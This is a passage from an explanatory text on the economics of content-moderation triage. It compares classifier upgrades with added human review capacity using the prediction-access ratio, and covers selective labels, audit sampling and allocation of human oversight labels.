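Suppose a better classifier splits the 600 items in band C of the five-band example into two bands. C1 has 100 items, each with a 25 percent chance of being harmful, and C2 has 500 items, each with a 1 percent chance. The other bands stay the same, and the reviewer still has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

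Without reviewers, the platform releases all of band C under the old classifier, including 30 harmful items, for a loss of 3,000 a day. Under the new one, it blocks C1, because 25 percent of the items there are harmful, which is above the cut-off of 1/6. It then blocks 75 harmless items, for a loss of 1,500, and releases five harmful ones in C2, for a loss of 500. The upgrade therefore reduces the daily loss by 1,000.

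It also changes which reviews are worthwhile. A review in C1 is worth 19 − 29 × 0.25 = 11.75, and a review in C2 is worth 91 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.09. The review order therefore changes from B, C, A, D to B, C1, A, D, and C2 is not reviewed.

| Review slots a day | Loss with the old classifier | Loss with the new classifier | Saving from the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,600 | 12,600 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 9,640 | 8,640 | 1,000 |
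| 400 | 9,285 | 7,465 | 1,820 |
| 900 | 7,510 | 7,050 | 460 |
| 3,000 | 6,074 | 6,029 | 45 |
| 10,000, all used, binding verdicts | 11,800 | 11,800 | 0 |

With 300 slots, reviewers spend all their time on band B under either classifier, so the saving from the new classifier stays at 1,000. The next 100 slots go to the mixed band C under the old classifier and avoid a loss of 355. Under the new one, they go to C1 and avoid a loss of 1,175. This difference of 820 raises the new classifier's saving to 1,820 with 400 slots.

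With 900 slots, the old classifier's weakness hardly matters, because reviewers see everything in band C anyway. With that classifier, reviews in the 600 slots left after band B avoid a loss of 2,130. With the new one, those slots cover C1, band A and 400 items from band D, and the reviews avoid a loss of only 1,590. The upgrade saves 1,000 through better automatic decisions but loses 540 of that because reviewers have less to correct. If binding verdicts decide every item, the scores have no influence and the upgrade saves nothing.

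Between 300 and 400 slots, each investment makes the other more valuable. Adding 100 slots alone saves 355 and upgrading the classifier alone saves 1,000, but doing both saves 2,175. Above 400 slots, each investment makes the other less valuable. A platform with 400 slots could save 1,775 by adding 500 more or 1,820 by upgrading, but only 2,235 by doing both.

A platform that can change its staffing gains more from the new classifier than the 460 in the table. If each review costs 2, the platform should do 900 reviews a day with the old classifier and 400 with the new one, because the next review would be worth 1.6, less than it costs. Losses and reviewer pay together fall from 9,310 to 8,265 a day, a gain of 1,045, of which 1,000 comes from paying for 500 fewer reviews.

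Reviewers are also an ongoing cost, while a classifier upgrade is paid for once, so its daily cost depends on how long it stays useful. If the upgrade costs 300,000 and lasts a year before new kinds of content make it obsolete, it costs about 820 a day. A platform with 900 slots that can't reduce its staff would lose money on it. If the upgrade lasts two years, it costs about 410 a day and is just worth buying.

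### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, introduced a ratio for comparing such investments when a public agency has too few tutors, grants or medical appointments to go round:

prediction-access ratio = gain from a little more capacity / gain from slightly better prediction

If the ratio is 3, a step in capacity does three times as much good as a step in prediction, so it is the better purchase as long as it costs less than three times as much. In general, the agency should expand capacity when:

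cost of the capacity step / cost of the prediction step < prediction-access ratio

We can calculate a rough version for the five-band example by comparing 100 more review slots, which cost 200 a day, with the upgrade.

| Slots now | Saving from 100 more | Saving from the upgrade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,320 | 1,000 | 1.32 |
| 300 | 355 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 355 | 1,820 | 0.20 |
| 900 | 160 | 460 | 0.35 |

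A platform with no reviewers should hire some before upgrading its classifier, unless the upgrade costs less than about 150 a day. With 400 review slots, the upgrade is the better purchase at any price up to about 1,025.

The ratio ranks the two options but doesn't show whether either is worth buying. With 900 slots and an upgrade that costs 500 a day, the rule favors the upgrade, but neither purchase covers its cost. The ratio also measures only one step at a time. Suppose a platform with 300 slots can hire for at most 100 more, and the upgrade costs 1,100 a day. The upgrade alone would save less than it costs, but it would save 1,820 once the platform has filled the extra slots.

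### Why scarce capacity usually matters more

Perdomo's first model assumes that the benefit people get from help follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An agency can help a fraction α of the population and picks those with the highest predicted benefit. The predictions explain a share γ² of the variance in benefits, so γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. Write z for the cut-off that a fraction α of a standard bell curve exceeds, and φ(z) for the height of the curve there. The average benefit per member of the population is then:

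V = αμ + γσφ(z)

The first term is what the agency would achieve by choosing people at random, and the second is what prediction adds. A little more capacity brings in the next person on the list, whose expected benefit is μ + γσz. A small increase in γ is worth σφ(z). When α is small, φ(z) is close to αz, so if the average benefit μ is small compared with σ, the ratio is roughly:

γ/α

Better prediction only improves the choice of the few people the agency can help, so its effect shrinks as α falls, while the benefit of helping one more person does not. If an agency helps 5 percent of the population with a correlation of 0.4, the ratio of the benefit from more coverage to the benefit from better prediction is 8 under the approximation and about 6.4 under the full formula. Going from 5 to 6 percent coverage would therefore do about six times as much good as raising the correlation from 0.40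 to 0.41.

In a second model, the benefit is all or nothing, such as whether a student graduates. When capacity is very scarce, the ratio is even larger, because it grows faster than 1/α as α shrinks. Perdomo concludes that an agency should then expand until it can help about as many people as would benefit before it works on the predictor. In the first model, the agency should expand capacity and improve the predictor together.

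Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted the ratio to a problem closer to triage. An office wants to find the worst-off fraction β of a population, such as the 15 percent who will be unemployed longest, and can screen a fraction α. Actual and predicted outcomes follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ, and R² = ρ² is the share of variance that the predictions explain. The share of the worst-off whom the office screens is:

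V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point below which a fraction α of a standard bell curve lies, and Φ₂ is the probability that both the predicted and the actual outcome fall below their cut-offs.

For equal small steps in α and R², they show that capacity wins, with a ratio of at least 1, in two ranges:

| Variance explained (R²) | Size of the worst-off group (β) | Capacity (α) |
|---|---|---|
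| 15 to 85% | 3 to 50% | No larger than the group |
| 20 to 50% | At least 15% | Up to 50% |

With R² and β both at 15 percent, the formula gives a ratio of 6.3 if the office can screen 5 percent of the population, 2.4 if it can screen 15 percent and 1.2 if it can screen 40 percent. When the office can screen few people, the next person on the list still has a fair chance of being in the worst-off group. As capacity grows, most of the people left on the list don't need help, so extra capacity finds fewer who do.

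Improving prediction helps more than adding capacity at two extremes. The first is when the predictions explain almost nothing. With R² at 1 percent and α and β at 15 percent, the ratio is 0.58. The second is when prediction is nearly perfect and capacity exactly matches the size of the group. An extra slot then still has about an even chance of going to someone in the group, but better prediction helps more because the remaining mistakes lie close to the cut-off, where a very small rise in R² corrects a large share of them.

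The first extreme depends on how one measures prediction. Increasing the explained variance from 1 to 2 percent raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.14, but going from 15 to 16 percent raises it only from 0.39 to 0.40. If each step is instead a 0.01 increase in correlation, the ratio changes from 0.58 to 2.9, which favors adding capacity. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 therefore means little until we compare it with the cost of the same two steps, and that comparison gives the same answer in either unit.

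### The German jobseekers

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the theory on German labour records covering 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 people. They trained a model on periods that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on those that began in 2015. The model explained 15 percent of the variance in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15 percent of the periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

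An office that used the model to screen a tenth of jobseekers would have found 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and screening a quarter would have found 56 percent. For groups of different sizes, finding three-quarters of the jobseekers with the longest unemployment required screening a share of all jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the group's own share. For example, the office would have had to screen about 40 percent of jobseekers to find three-quarters of the 15 percent who were out of work for over a year.

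The researchers then compared ten extra points of capacity with ten extra points of R². They simulated the better model by shrinking all its errors in the same proportion. With the actual model, adding capacity did more good over a wide range, as the theory predicts. If the office instead started by choosing people at random, improving prediction did more good once the office could screen at least 10 percent of them. Below that, the office could screen too few people for even a much better ranking to help much.

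They also tried a decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper. With the tree, the share of people found fell by only 1 to 8 percent, so an office could use it and make up the difference by screening a few more people.

The study used past records, so its results show whom an office would have found, but not whether a caseworker would have recognised their need or whether the support would have got them a job sooner. Real improvements may also be less even than the simulated one. For example, the more complex model was better than the tree mainly at distinguishing longer periods of unemployment.

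### What the later work changes

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) removes the approach's need for bell curves. A planner takes a data set with known outcomes, works out the best allocation for many combinations of capacity and prediction, and plots the results as a surface. The ratio at any point is the slope in one direction divided by the slope in the other. If the planner has split a fixed budget between capacity and prediction as well as possible, this ratio must equal the ratio of their costs, because otherwise moving money from one to the other would do more good.

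The researchers applied this to a hypothetical cash-transfer programme, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Better prediction meant surveying more households, at 13 dollars each, and more capacity meant making more transfers of 100 dollars. At a typical starting point, with 20 percent of households surveyed and 5 percent receiving money, adding transfers reached many more poor households than adding surveys. But each transfer cost nearly eight times as much as a survey, which cancelled out the advantage, so the programme was already spending its money about as well as it could.

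That result holds when every household below the poverty line counts equally. When the researchers gave more weight to money for the very poorest, they found that the planner should spend more on surveys and less on transfers.

The result in the five-band example depends just as much on the cost the platform assigns to releasing a harmful item. If that cost were 1,000 instead of 100, the platform would have to block all of band C under the old classifier. The upgrade would let it release C2, which would save 4,900 a day without reviewers. The best 100 review slots would then be in band D and would save about 1,520. The ratio of review savings to upgrade savings at zero slots would fall from 1.32 to 0.31, so a change in this cost alone could change which purchase is better to make first.

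Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also studied which data on German jobseekers were worth collecting. Records of people's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the gain, and four other groups of data added little. The costs of the data were unknown, so the researchers assumed each group cost as much as five points of capacity. On that assumption, the agency should buy the most useful data first and then spend on capacity.

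Predicting which individuals need help isn't always the best way to target it. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only if inequality between units is low and the budget is high. Results from studies of real programmes vary. According to Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, school warning systems in Wisconsin could deliver much of their value without predictions about individual students, but individual targeting worked much better than neighbourhood targeting for preventing evictions.

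### What a check is worth in grants

The welfare office from the earlier section already has risk scores as good as the data allow, so its choice is between paying for more home visits and paying for more grants. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues prove that if it visits the right households, one more visit is worth 1 − q grants, where q is the risk at the upper edge of the band it visits.

In the example with 300 grants and 200 visits, q was 0.85, so one more visit is worth 0.15 grants, the chance that the visit shows a grant isn't needed. The distribution of risk affects this exchange rate only through q.

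The best split of the budget follows directly. The office should buy visits until their value in grants equals their relative cost, which puts the upper edge at:

q = 1 − (cost of a visit / cost of a grant)

If a visit costs a tenth as much as a grant, the upper edge should be at 0.90, so the office is making too few visits. For the same money, it could make about 252 visits and give 295 grants, but it would reach about 290 households in need instead of 289, so the original split was already close to the best one. If a visit costs 30 percent as much as a grant, the edge should be at 0.70 and the office should make fewer visits. It should make no visits if a visit costs as much as a grant, or if there isn't enough money to directly help everyone above the cut-off.

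The theorem assumes that a visit always shows correctly whether a household is in need. If visitors instead recognise 90 percent of households in need and mistakenly approve 5 percent of the others, a visit can lead the office to deny a grant to a household in need that would otherwise have received one. If an extra grant still lets the office reach 0.81 more households, a visit at the 0.85 edge is worth about 0.12 grants instead of 0.15. Visits to households with very high scores lose the most value, because few of these households would receive a grant by mistake without a visit, and many could be wrongly denied one after it.

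### When reviewers make mistakes

The models behind the prediction-access ratio also leave out reviewers' mistakes. In the jobseeker study, a person at risk counts as found as soon as the office screens her. If caseworkers recognised a constant 90 percent of the at-risk people they screened, the ratio would stay the same. Nobody in that model gets help without screening, so missed cases would reduce the gains from capacity and from prediction by the same proportion.

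A triage system is different because the classifier also decides items by itself, so worse reviewers strengthen the case for spending money on the classifier. At 300 slots, the upgrade saves 1,000 however good the reviewer is, because the saving comes from items she never sees. Using 600 more slots to review band C would save 3,000 with a perfect reviewer, 2,130 with the usual reviewer, and 1,230 with one who has a detection rate of 60 percent.

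That comparison still assumes that a longer queue doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose detection is 90 percent when reviewers see only band B, but falls to 60 percent for the whole queue when the platform adds band C. Reviewing band C saves 1,230 a day, but the extra mistakes in band B lose 1,800, so the platform is 570 a day worse off and the prediction-access ratio is negative.

The same effect can appear in the Gaussian model. The office with a ratio of 2.4 screens 15 percent of the population. If screening one more percent lowers its detection rate from 90 to 88 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.3. If detection falls to about 85 percent, the extra screening does not increase the total number of people found.

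However, a platform can add staff without lengthening the queue. If it keeps bands B and C in the queue and hires enough people to raise detection from 60 percent back to 90, it saves 2,700 a day. A formula that measures capacity by the number of items screened would show no increase. When reviewers miss things because of their load, a platform should consider hiring more people to do the existing reviews better.

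Assuming that false positives are harmless also favors adding capacity. This is reasonable for jobseekers, who lose little if a caseworker offers help they didn't need. Perdomo limits the original results to goods that benefit most of the people who might receive them, and excludes cases like invasive medical tests. Content moderation is closer to the excluded cases, because wrongly blocking a post does harm. If it did no harm, even binding reviews of band E would reduce losses instead of increasing them.

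### When the classifier takes the easy cases

The upgrade that split C into C1 and C2 raised the share of harmful items in the queue. In 400 reviews of B and C1, 21 percent of the items are harmful, compared with 10 percent when reviewers see all of B and C. Other upgrades lower the share.

Suppose a new classifier recognises 40 of the 60 harmful items in band B with near certainty and blocks them. That leaves 260 items for review, and 20 of them (7.7 percent) are harmful. If the reviewer still caught 90 percent of those 20, the band's loss would fall from 840 to 440.

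But the 40 items were probably the obvious ones. Her 90 percent average could have been 95 percent on the obvious items and 80 percent on the subtle ones. In that case she now misses four of the 20, the loss is 640, and the upgrade saves 200 instead of 400. If she also catches only 60 percent of the subtle items because harmful items are rarer, she misses eight and the loss rises to 1,040. That is 200 more than before the upgrade, although using the 40 freed review slots in band C could recover about 140 of it.

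As with band D, the result would be better if she also flagged fewer harmless items. The platform should therefore measure her accuracy on the items the new classifier would leave for her, rather than reuse the figure from the old queue.

Reviewers may also lose skills over time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays to keep its staff in practice while an automated checker helps them. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors in normal operation, but 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 percent and 75 percent.

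Those figures come from assumed values, and the gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods as staff retrain. The closest real evidence Gan and Gan cite is a colonoscopy study. After several clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

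Triage reviewers keep practising on the items the classifier escalates, but they may see fewer of the straightforward examples that new reviewers learn from. If a platform needs its reviewers to take over when the classifier fails, it should include the cost of keeping them in practice in the cost of the upgrade. In Gan and Gan's illustration, guaranteeing at least 50 percent detection during any failure raised total costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker, but didn't raise them for those with weaker ones.

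### Accuracy in the wrong place

A vendor might instead offer an upgrade that splits band E. Of the band's 7,000 items, 1,000 would have a 1 percent chance of being harmful, and the other 6,000 less than a 0.1 percent chance. The platform would release both groups by default, and binding reviews would make outcomes worse in both. The platform would therefore handle these items exactly as it did before, and the upgrade would save nothing.

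Judged by AUC, this is the better upgrade:

| Classifier | AUC | Highest daily saving in the staffing table |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | – |
| Splits band C | 0.915 | 1,820 |
| Splits band E | 0.921 | 0 |

Band E contains most of the harmless items, so sorting it better improves the order of many pairs. But the better sorting doesn't move any item past the cut-off for blocking or into the range where a review is worthwhile.

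Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, can mislead even more. Without reviewers, the original classifier makes 360 mistakes a day and is 96.4 percent accurate. After the upgrade to band C, the platform makes 410 mistakes a day because it blocks 75 more harmless items along with 25 more harmful ones. Its accuracy falls to 95.9 percent, even though the upgrade reduces losses by 1,000.

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, propose a measure for classifiers that pass their doubtful items to people. If a classifier passes on a share r of items and is right on a share a of the rest, and an error does k times as much harm as a correct decision does good, its value per item is:

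(1 − r)(a − k(1 − a))

A classifier with a value of zero is no better than sending every item to reviewers. Suppose k is 9. One classifier is right on 88 percent of all items, but it sends the least certain 20 percent to reviewers and is right on 95 percent of the rest, so its value is 0.40. Another is right on 90 percent of all items, but it is overconfident, so it sends only 5 percent to reviewers and is right on 92 percent of the rest. Its value is 0.19, less than half that of the first, even though it is more accurate overall. In experiments, Sayin and colleagues found that simple, well-calibrated models often did better by this measure than complex ones that were hard to calibrate.

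Their measure gives every review the same value however many there are, so it doesn't account for a shortage of reviewers. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, take capacity into account. In their model, an alert makes people more likely to ask for attention, but some ask without one, and everyone who asks competes for a limited number of places. Suppose 60 percent of people with an alert ask, and 10 percent of those without. Among 100 people, it is best to alert the 60 with the highest scores if there are 40 places, but only the top 30 if there are 10.

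Capacity therefore determines which part of the ranking has to be accurate. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring a classifier only at the thresholds the organisation would use. They based a simulation on sepsis warnings from eight New York hospitals and simulated how patients and staff would respond. Up to 22.8 percent more of the patients who needed help got it with a model whose AUC was 0.806 than with one whose AUC was 0.826.

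Hiring reviewers can change which classifier a platform should buy. Before deciding, the platform should test each candidate classifier at each staffing level it can afford, using a sample of items with known answers. It should then add up the losses for each combination, based on how accurate reviewers are on the queue that combination would give them.

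## Reserve some reviews to check the classifier

So far, we have valued a review only by its effect on the item reviewed. A review also produces a label, which can show that the classifier's scores for similar items are wrong. A platform that reviews only bands B and C gets labels only for those bands, so it can't test the classifier on the others.

### Selective labels

Suppose scammers find a new wording that the classifier doesn't recognise. Of the 7,000 items in band E each day, 100 now use it, and 30 of those are harmful. The platform releases all 100 without review, so nobody records that 30 were harmful. When the platform retrains its classifier on reviewers' verdicts, the training data contains none of these posts, and the classifier keeps giving such posts a score of 0.002.

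Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because a platform learns outcomes only for the items it chose to review. Reviewers tend to expose mistakes in the other direction. If the classifier gave harmless posts a score of 0.2, they would go to reviewers, who would clear most of them. Users' reports can reveal some of the harmful posts the platform released, but not the scams that victims never notice. Band A has a similar problem, because the platform learns that it wrongly blocked a post only if the author appeals.

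Selective labels also distort measurements of the classifier. If the platform reviews bands A, B and C and its reviewers are always right, they find 150 harmful items, 120 of which scored above the cut-off of 1/6. The classifier appears to catch 80 percent of harmful items, but it catches only 60 percent of the full 200. It also appears to flag 33 percent of harmless items, when the true figure is 2.9 percent. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes for the point that an analysis has to account for how the first test selected cases for checking.

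### Audit the items nobody reviews

The platform can find out what it is missing by reviewing a random sample of the items it releases. Before the new scam appears, bands D and E contain 9,000 items, 50 of them harmful. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes no harmful items is (1 − 50/9,000)³⁰⁰, or about 19 percent.

If 1 percent of the items were harmful, a sample of 300 would still miss them all about 5 percent of the time. Reviewers who find no harmful items in the sample can therefore only conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 1 percent of the items are harmful, or 90 a day.

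That bound is low enough to show that the platform shouldn't review all of bands D and E, because a review by the usual reviewer is worth its cost of 2 only if the item has more than a 3.3 percent chance of being harmful. But only about 67 of the 300 items come from band D. Even if all 67 were harmless, the upper bound for band D alone would be 4.4 percent, so the audit can't rule out that this band is worth reviewing. The audit would also have a 37 percent chance of including none of the 30 harmful posts from the new scam.

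The labels must be more accurate than ordinary verdicts. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would wrongly flag about 15 of the 300 items, while the sample contains only one or two harmful ones. Carefully reviewing the flagged items a second time removes most of these false alarms with little extra work. If reviewers still miss a tenth of the harmful items, the platform should divide its estimate by 0.9, which raises the upper bound to 1.1 percent.

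The platform could instead sample items with higher scores more often. The table compares three ways to choose 300 items. The last column shows the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful post from the new scam, and the other columns describe the bands before the scam appeared.

| Chance of selection | Reviews in D | Reviews in E | Harmful items found on average | Chance of finding none | Standard error of the estimated total | Chance of catching the scam |
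|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all items | 67 | 233 | 1.7 | 19% | 39 | 63% |
| Proportional to the score | 216 | 84 | 4.1 | 2% | 39 | 30% |
| Proportional to the square root of the score | 138 | 162 | 2.8 | 6% | 33 | 50% |

A weighted sample contains too many high-scoring items, so the platform has to correct for this. With sampling proportional to the score, each item in band D has a 10.8 percent chance of selection and each item in band E a 1.2 percent chance. A harmful item found in D therefore stands for 1/0.108, or about 9 items, and one found in E stands for about 83. If reviewers find four in D and none in E, the estimate is 37 harmful items. Scaling up 4 out of 300 without the correction would give 120.

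DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) use the same correction in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* to train a system that assigns items to experts. To save money, they measure the performance of at most one expert on each training example, then divide each result by its probability of being selected. On average, this gives the same estimate as measuring every expert on every example.

Sampling by score finds more than twice as many harmful items as equal sampling, but its estimate of the total is no more precise, because a single find in band E changes the estimate by 83. It is also the worst of the three methods at catching the scam, because it relies on the scores the audit is meant to check. Sampling by score is useful for collecting harmful training examples, and equal sampling for finding harm the classifier misses. A platform can mix the two if the software records each item's chance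 of selection and that chance is never zero, because no correction can account for items that could not have been selected.

### Keep reviewing what is still uncertain

A fixed audit samples a band at the same rate however much evidence the platform already has about it. KL-PBD, the learning algorithm that Saketos and colleagues developed for their model of language models and experts, instead reviews each group of answers until it has enough evidence to stop. It groups answers into 21 levels by how many of 20 attempts at the same question agree, and it can learn how often the answers at each level are right only by sending queries to an expert.

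The obvious way to estimate accuracy at a given level is to use the share of reviewed answers that were right, but this estimate can get stuck too high. Suppose the system should accept only answers with at least a 75 percent chance of being right, and 60 percent of answers at one level are right. If the first answer reviewed is right, the estimate is 100 percent. The system then accepts every answer at that level, gets no more labels and never corrects the estimate. If the first answer is wrong, reviews continue and the estimate can recover.

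KL-PBD avoids this trap by acting on a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the labels. After N reviews, of which a share ĥ were right, this is the smallest q for which:

N × [ĥ ln(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) ln((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

T is the total number of queries the system expects to handle. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly an accuracy of q would explain the results. With no labels, the estimate is zero, so the algorithm assumes the answers are wrong. For T = 100,000 and a level where 90 percent of the reviewed answers were right, the estimate rises as follows:

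| Reviews | Pessimistic estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

If an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and there is no queue, the estimate passes the 75 percent cut-off after about 190 reviews. (With a queue, the cut-off also depends on the backlog.) Each review costs 0.15 more than accepting the answer, so the total extra cost is about 29. A level with 78 percent accuracy needs about 5,650 reviews because it is so close to the cut-off. Each of those reviews costs only 0.03 more than accepting the answer, for a total extra cost of about 170.

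Saketos and colleagues measure regret, the extra loss from having to learn each level's accuracy, compared with a policy that knew every level's accuracy from the start and faced the same queue. They prove that if every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the cut-offs, regret grows at most with the logarithm of the number of queries. Going from 100,000 to a million queries raises this bound by only about a fifth. In the worst case, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so ten times as many queries raise it about threefold. In both cases, the average regret per query shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

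They tested KL-PBD on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The table shows the average regret over 100,000 queries for one of their three language models, Qwen3-0.6B. A regret of 100 is equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers.

| Questions | KL-PBD | Less cautious KL-PBD+ | Uses the share right so far | Trusts the model's confidence |
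|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

The method that used the proportion correct so far was also unpredictable. On NuminaMath with another model, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, depending largely on whether chance early results had led it to stop the reviews.

However, KL-PBD's pessimism can make it perform worse than simply trusting the model's confidence. This happened in three of the nine combinations of model and question set, where the confidence was accurate enough that learning added more regret than it prevented. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine. Its caution depends on the ratio of answers received to answers reviewed at each level, so it needs less evidence where it has already reviewed a large share.

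In these simulations, each level's accuracy never changes. Once KL-PBD has enough evidence to accept a level, it may get no further labels from it. If the classifier later becomes less reliable there, the algorithm won't detect the change, so a platform that uses KL-PBD still needs a small permanent audit.

### Labels that help later posts

In Lykouris and Weng's model, a wrong default for unreviewed posts can affect every later post of the same type. They criticise methods that rely on optimism alone, assuming that a review will help the current post as much as the evidence allows. This optimism has much the same effect as KL-PBD's pessimism about the classifier, since both lead to more reviews where little is known.

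But this kind of optimism doesn't account for how the label could improve decisions on later posts. For example, the platform may be unsure whether to leave up or take down a certain type of post, where each wrong decision causes a loss of 0.5. If the time and delay of a review count as a loss of 2, the review isn't worthwhile for one post. If 1,000 more posts of that type are coming, it could prevent a loss of up to 500. This problem doesn't arise in KL-PBD because the only alternative to a review there is to accept the answer.

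Lykouris and Weng solve this by adding a second queue. When a post arrives, the algorithm estimates how much the platform could lose by having the wrong default for that type of post. If the estimate is above a threshold, the post joins the second queue, which reviewers serve first. This queue holds only one post at a time, so learning can't use up the reviewers' capacity. The average extra loss from learning shrinks with the square root of the running time, so running the system a hundred times as long cuts it to about a tenth.

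They also argue against permanently setting aside part of the team to label posts, because a fixed share can't adapt to changes in arrivals and may waste capacity. That is a good argument against a rigid daily quota, but it doesn't rule out an audit with a monthly target that reviewers complete when the main queue is short, as long as the sample also includes posts from busy periods.

### Divide the labels among tasks

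A company may need to check an AI system on many tasks at once, and some tasks need more human labels than others. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of human labels among tasks to estimate an average for each one, such as the mean answer to a survey question. The AI predicts every answer, and the human labels correct its errors.

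For each task, they define a difficulty A, which is the variance left in people's answers after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If w is the task's importance and c is the cost of a label, the number of labels should be proportional to:

√(wA/c)

A task that is four times as difficult should therefore get twice as many labels. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the score, as in the audit table, is almost the same rule, because the variance of a rare outcome is close to its probability.

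The tasks' difficulties are unknown at the start, so the paper's method, TRD-UCB, estimates them as it collects labels. It starts with three labels per task, then gives each new label to the task with the highest value of w(Â + b)/(cn²), where Â is the estimated difficulty, n is the number of labels so far and b is a bonus that is larger for tasks with few labels. The bonus helps keep the method from neglecting a task whose first few labels made it look easy.

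In a synthetic experiment with 100 tasks, TRD-UCB needed up to 22.7 percent fewer labels to match the error of dividing labels equally among tasks. The reduction was at most 4.5 percent on a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, where a language model had predicted each person's answers from their profile. The survey experiment drew repeatedly from answers already collected. In both experiments, the two methods used the AI's predictions in the same way, so the reductions come only from how the labels were divided.

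The survey offered less room for improvement because its questions were closer in difficulty. The hardest was ten times as difficult as the easiest, so the square-root rule would give it only about three times as many labels. When the researchers artificially increased that ratio to about 100, the method's error was 18 percent lower than with an equal division. An equal division did best when they made the questions more alike.

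With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, an equal division also had a lower error on the original survey, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. If nearly all the early answers to a question were "yes", it looked easy, so the adaptive method gave it fewer labels while its estimate was still wrong. This is a milder form of the selective-label problem, and a larger bonus reduced it. A platform with a few hundred audit labels a month would probably do better with a fixed division among its bands than with an adaptive one.

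### Which machine reports deserve a human check

Ham and colleagues consider a platform that wants to test a claim about a whole set of items, for example that the share of harmful items among its released posts is 0.5 percent rather than 2 percent. The platform can have a second AI model check some posts and ask a person to follow up on some of the model's reports. A human check adds only the information that the model's report didn't provide, so checking some reports is much more useful than checking others.

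Say the second model flags 80 percent of harmful posts and 10 percent of harmless ones. The chance that a post is harmful then depends on the model's report and on which claim is true:

| Report | If 0.5% of posts are harmful | If 2% of posts are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.9% | 14.0% |
| Not flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If the true share is 2 percent, checking a flagged post provides about 29 times as much evidence, measured by KL divergence, as checking an unflagged post, and nearly seven times as much as checking a random one. To keep the probability of each kind of wrong conclusion below 5 percent, the platform would need roughly 200 human reviews of random posts on average. With the second model, it would need about 260 machine checks and 30 human reviews.

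Even a report of extreme harm would deserve little follow-up if it were almost certainly right. This differs from ordinary escalation because the losses on individual posts don't matter when testing the overall share.

Ham and colleagues' method, SCALE, chooses after each result whether to use the AI, a person or both, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In their numerical examples, it cost up to 39 percent less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human reviews were neither very cheap nor very expensive.

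These savings depend on knowing the second model's error rates. If it flagged 11.5 percent of harmless posts instead of 10, it would flag more posts even if the share of harmful ones stayed at 0.5 percent, and the platform might conclude that harm had increased. Ham and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates from a pilot in which both the AI and a person judge every item, and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. The second model also needs to recognise harmful posts the classifier misses, or both will overlook the new scam.

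### How much of the budget to spend on learning

A platform can decide how many reviews to reserve by comparing their cost with the cost of discovering problems late. The new scam causes a loss of 3,000 a day. If the platform knew about the scam, it could review those 100 posts, which would reduce the loss to 370 and cost 200 in reviewer pay. Each day that the scam goes undiscovered therefore costs the platform 2,430.

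Let n be the number of randomly chosen released items that reviewers audit each day. They find one of the scam's harmful posts every 300/n days on average. If they need to see three before they recognise the pattern, discovery takes about 900/n days. More generally, let L be the avoidable loss per day, W/n the number of days until discovery, G the number of days between new problems and c the cost of an audit review. The average daily cost is then:

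cn + LW/(Gn)

This is lowest when:

n = √(LW/(Gc))

If a new problem of this size appears every 100 days and a review costs 2, the best number of audit reviews is about 105 a day, or a tenth of all reviews if the platform also reviews bands B and C. If the platform can't hire, c is the shadow price of a review slot. With 900 slots, an audit review replaces a band C review worth 3.55, so the best number falls to 78. With 300 slots, it replaces a band B review worth 13.2, and the best number falls to 41.

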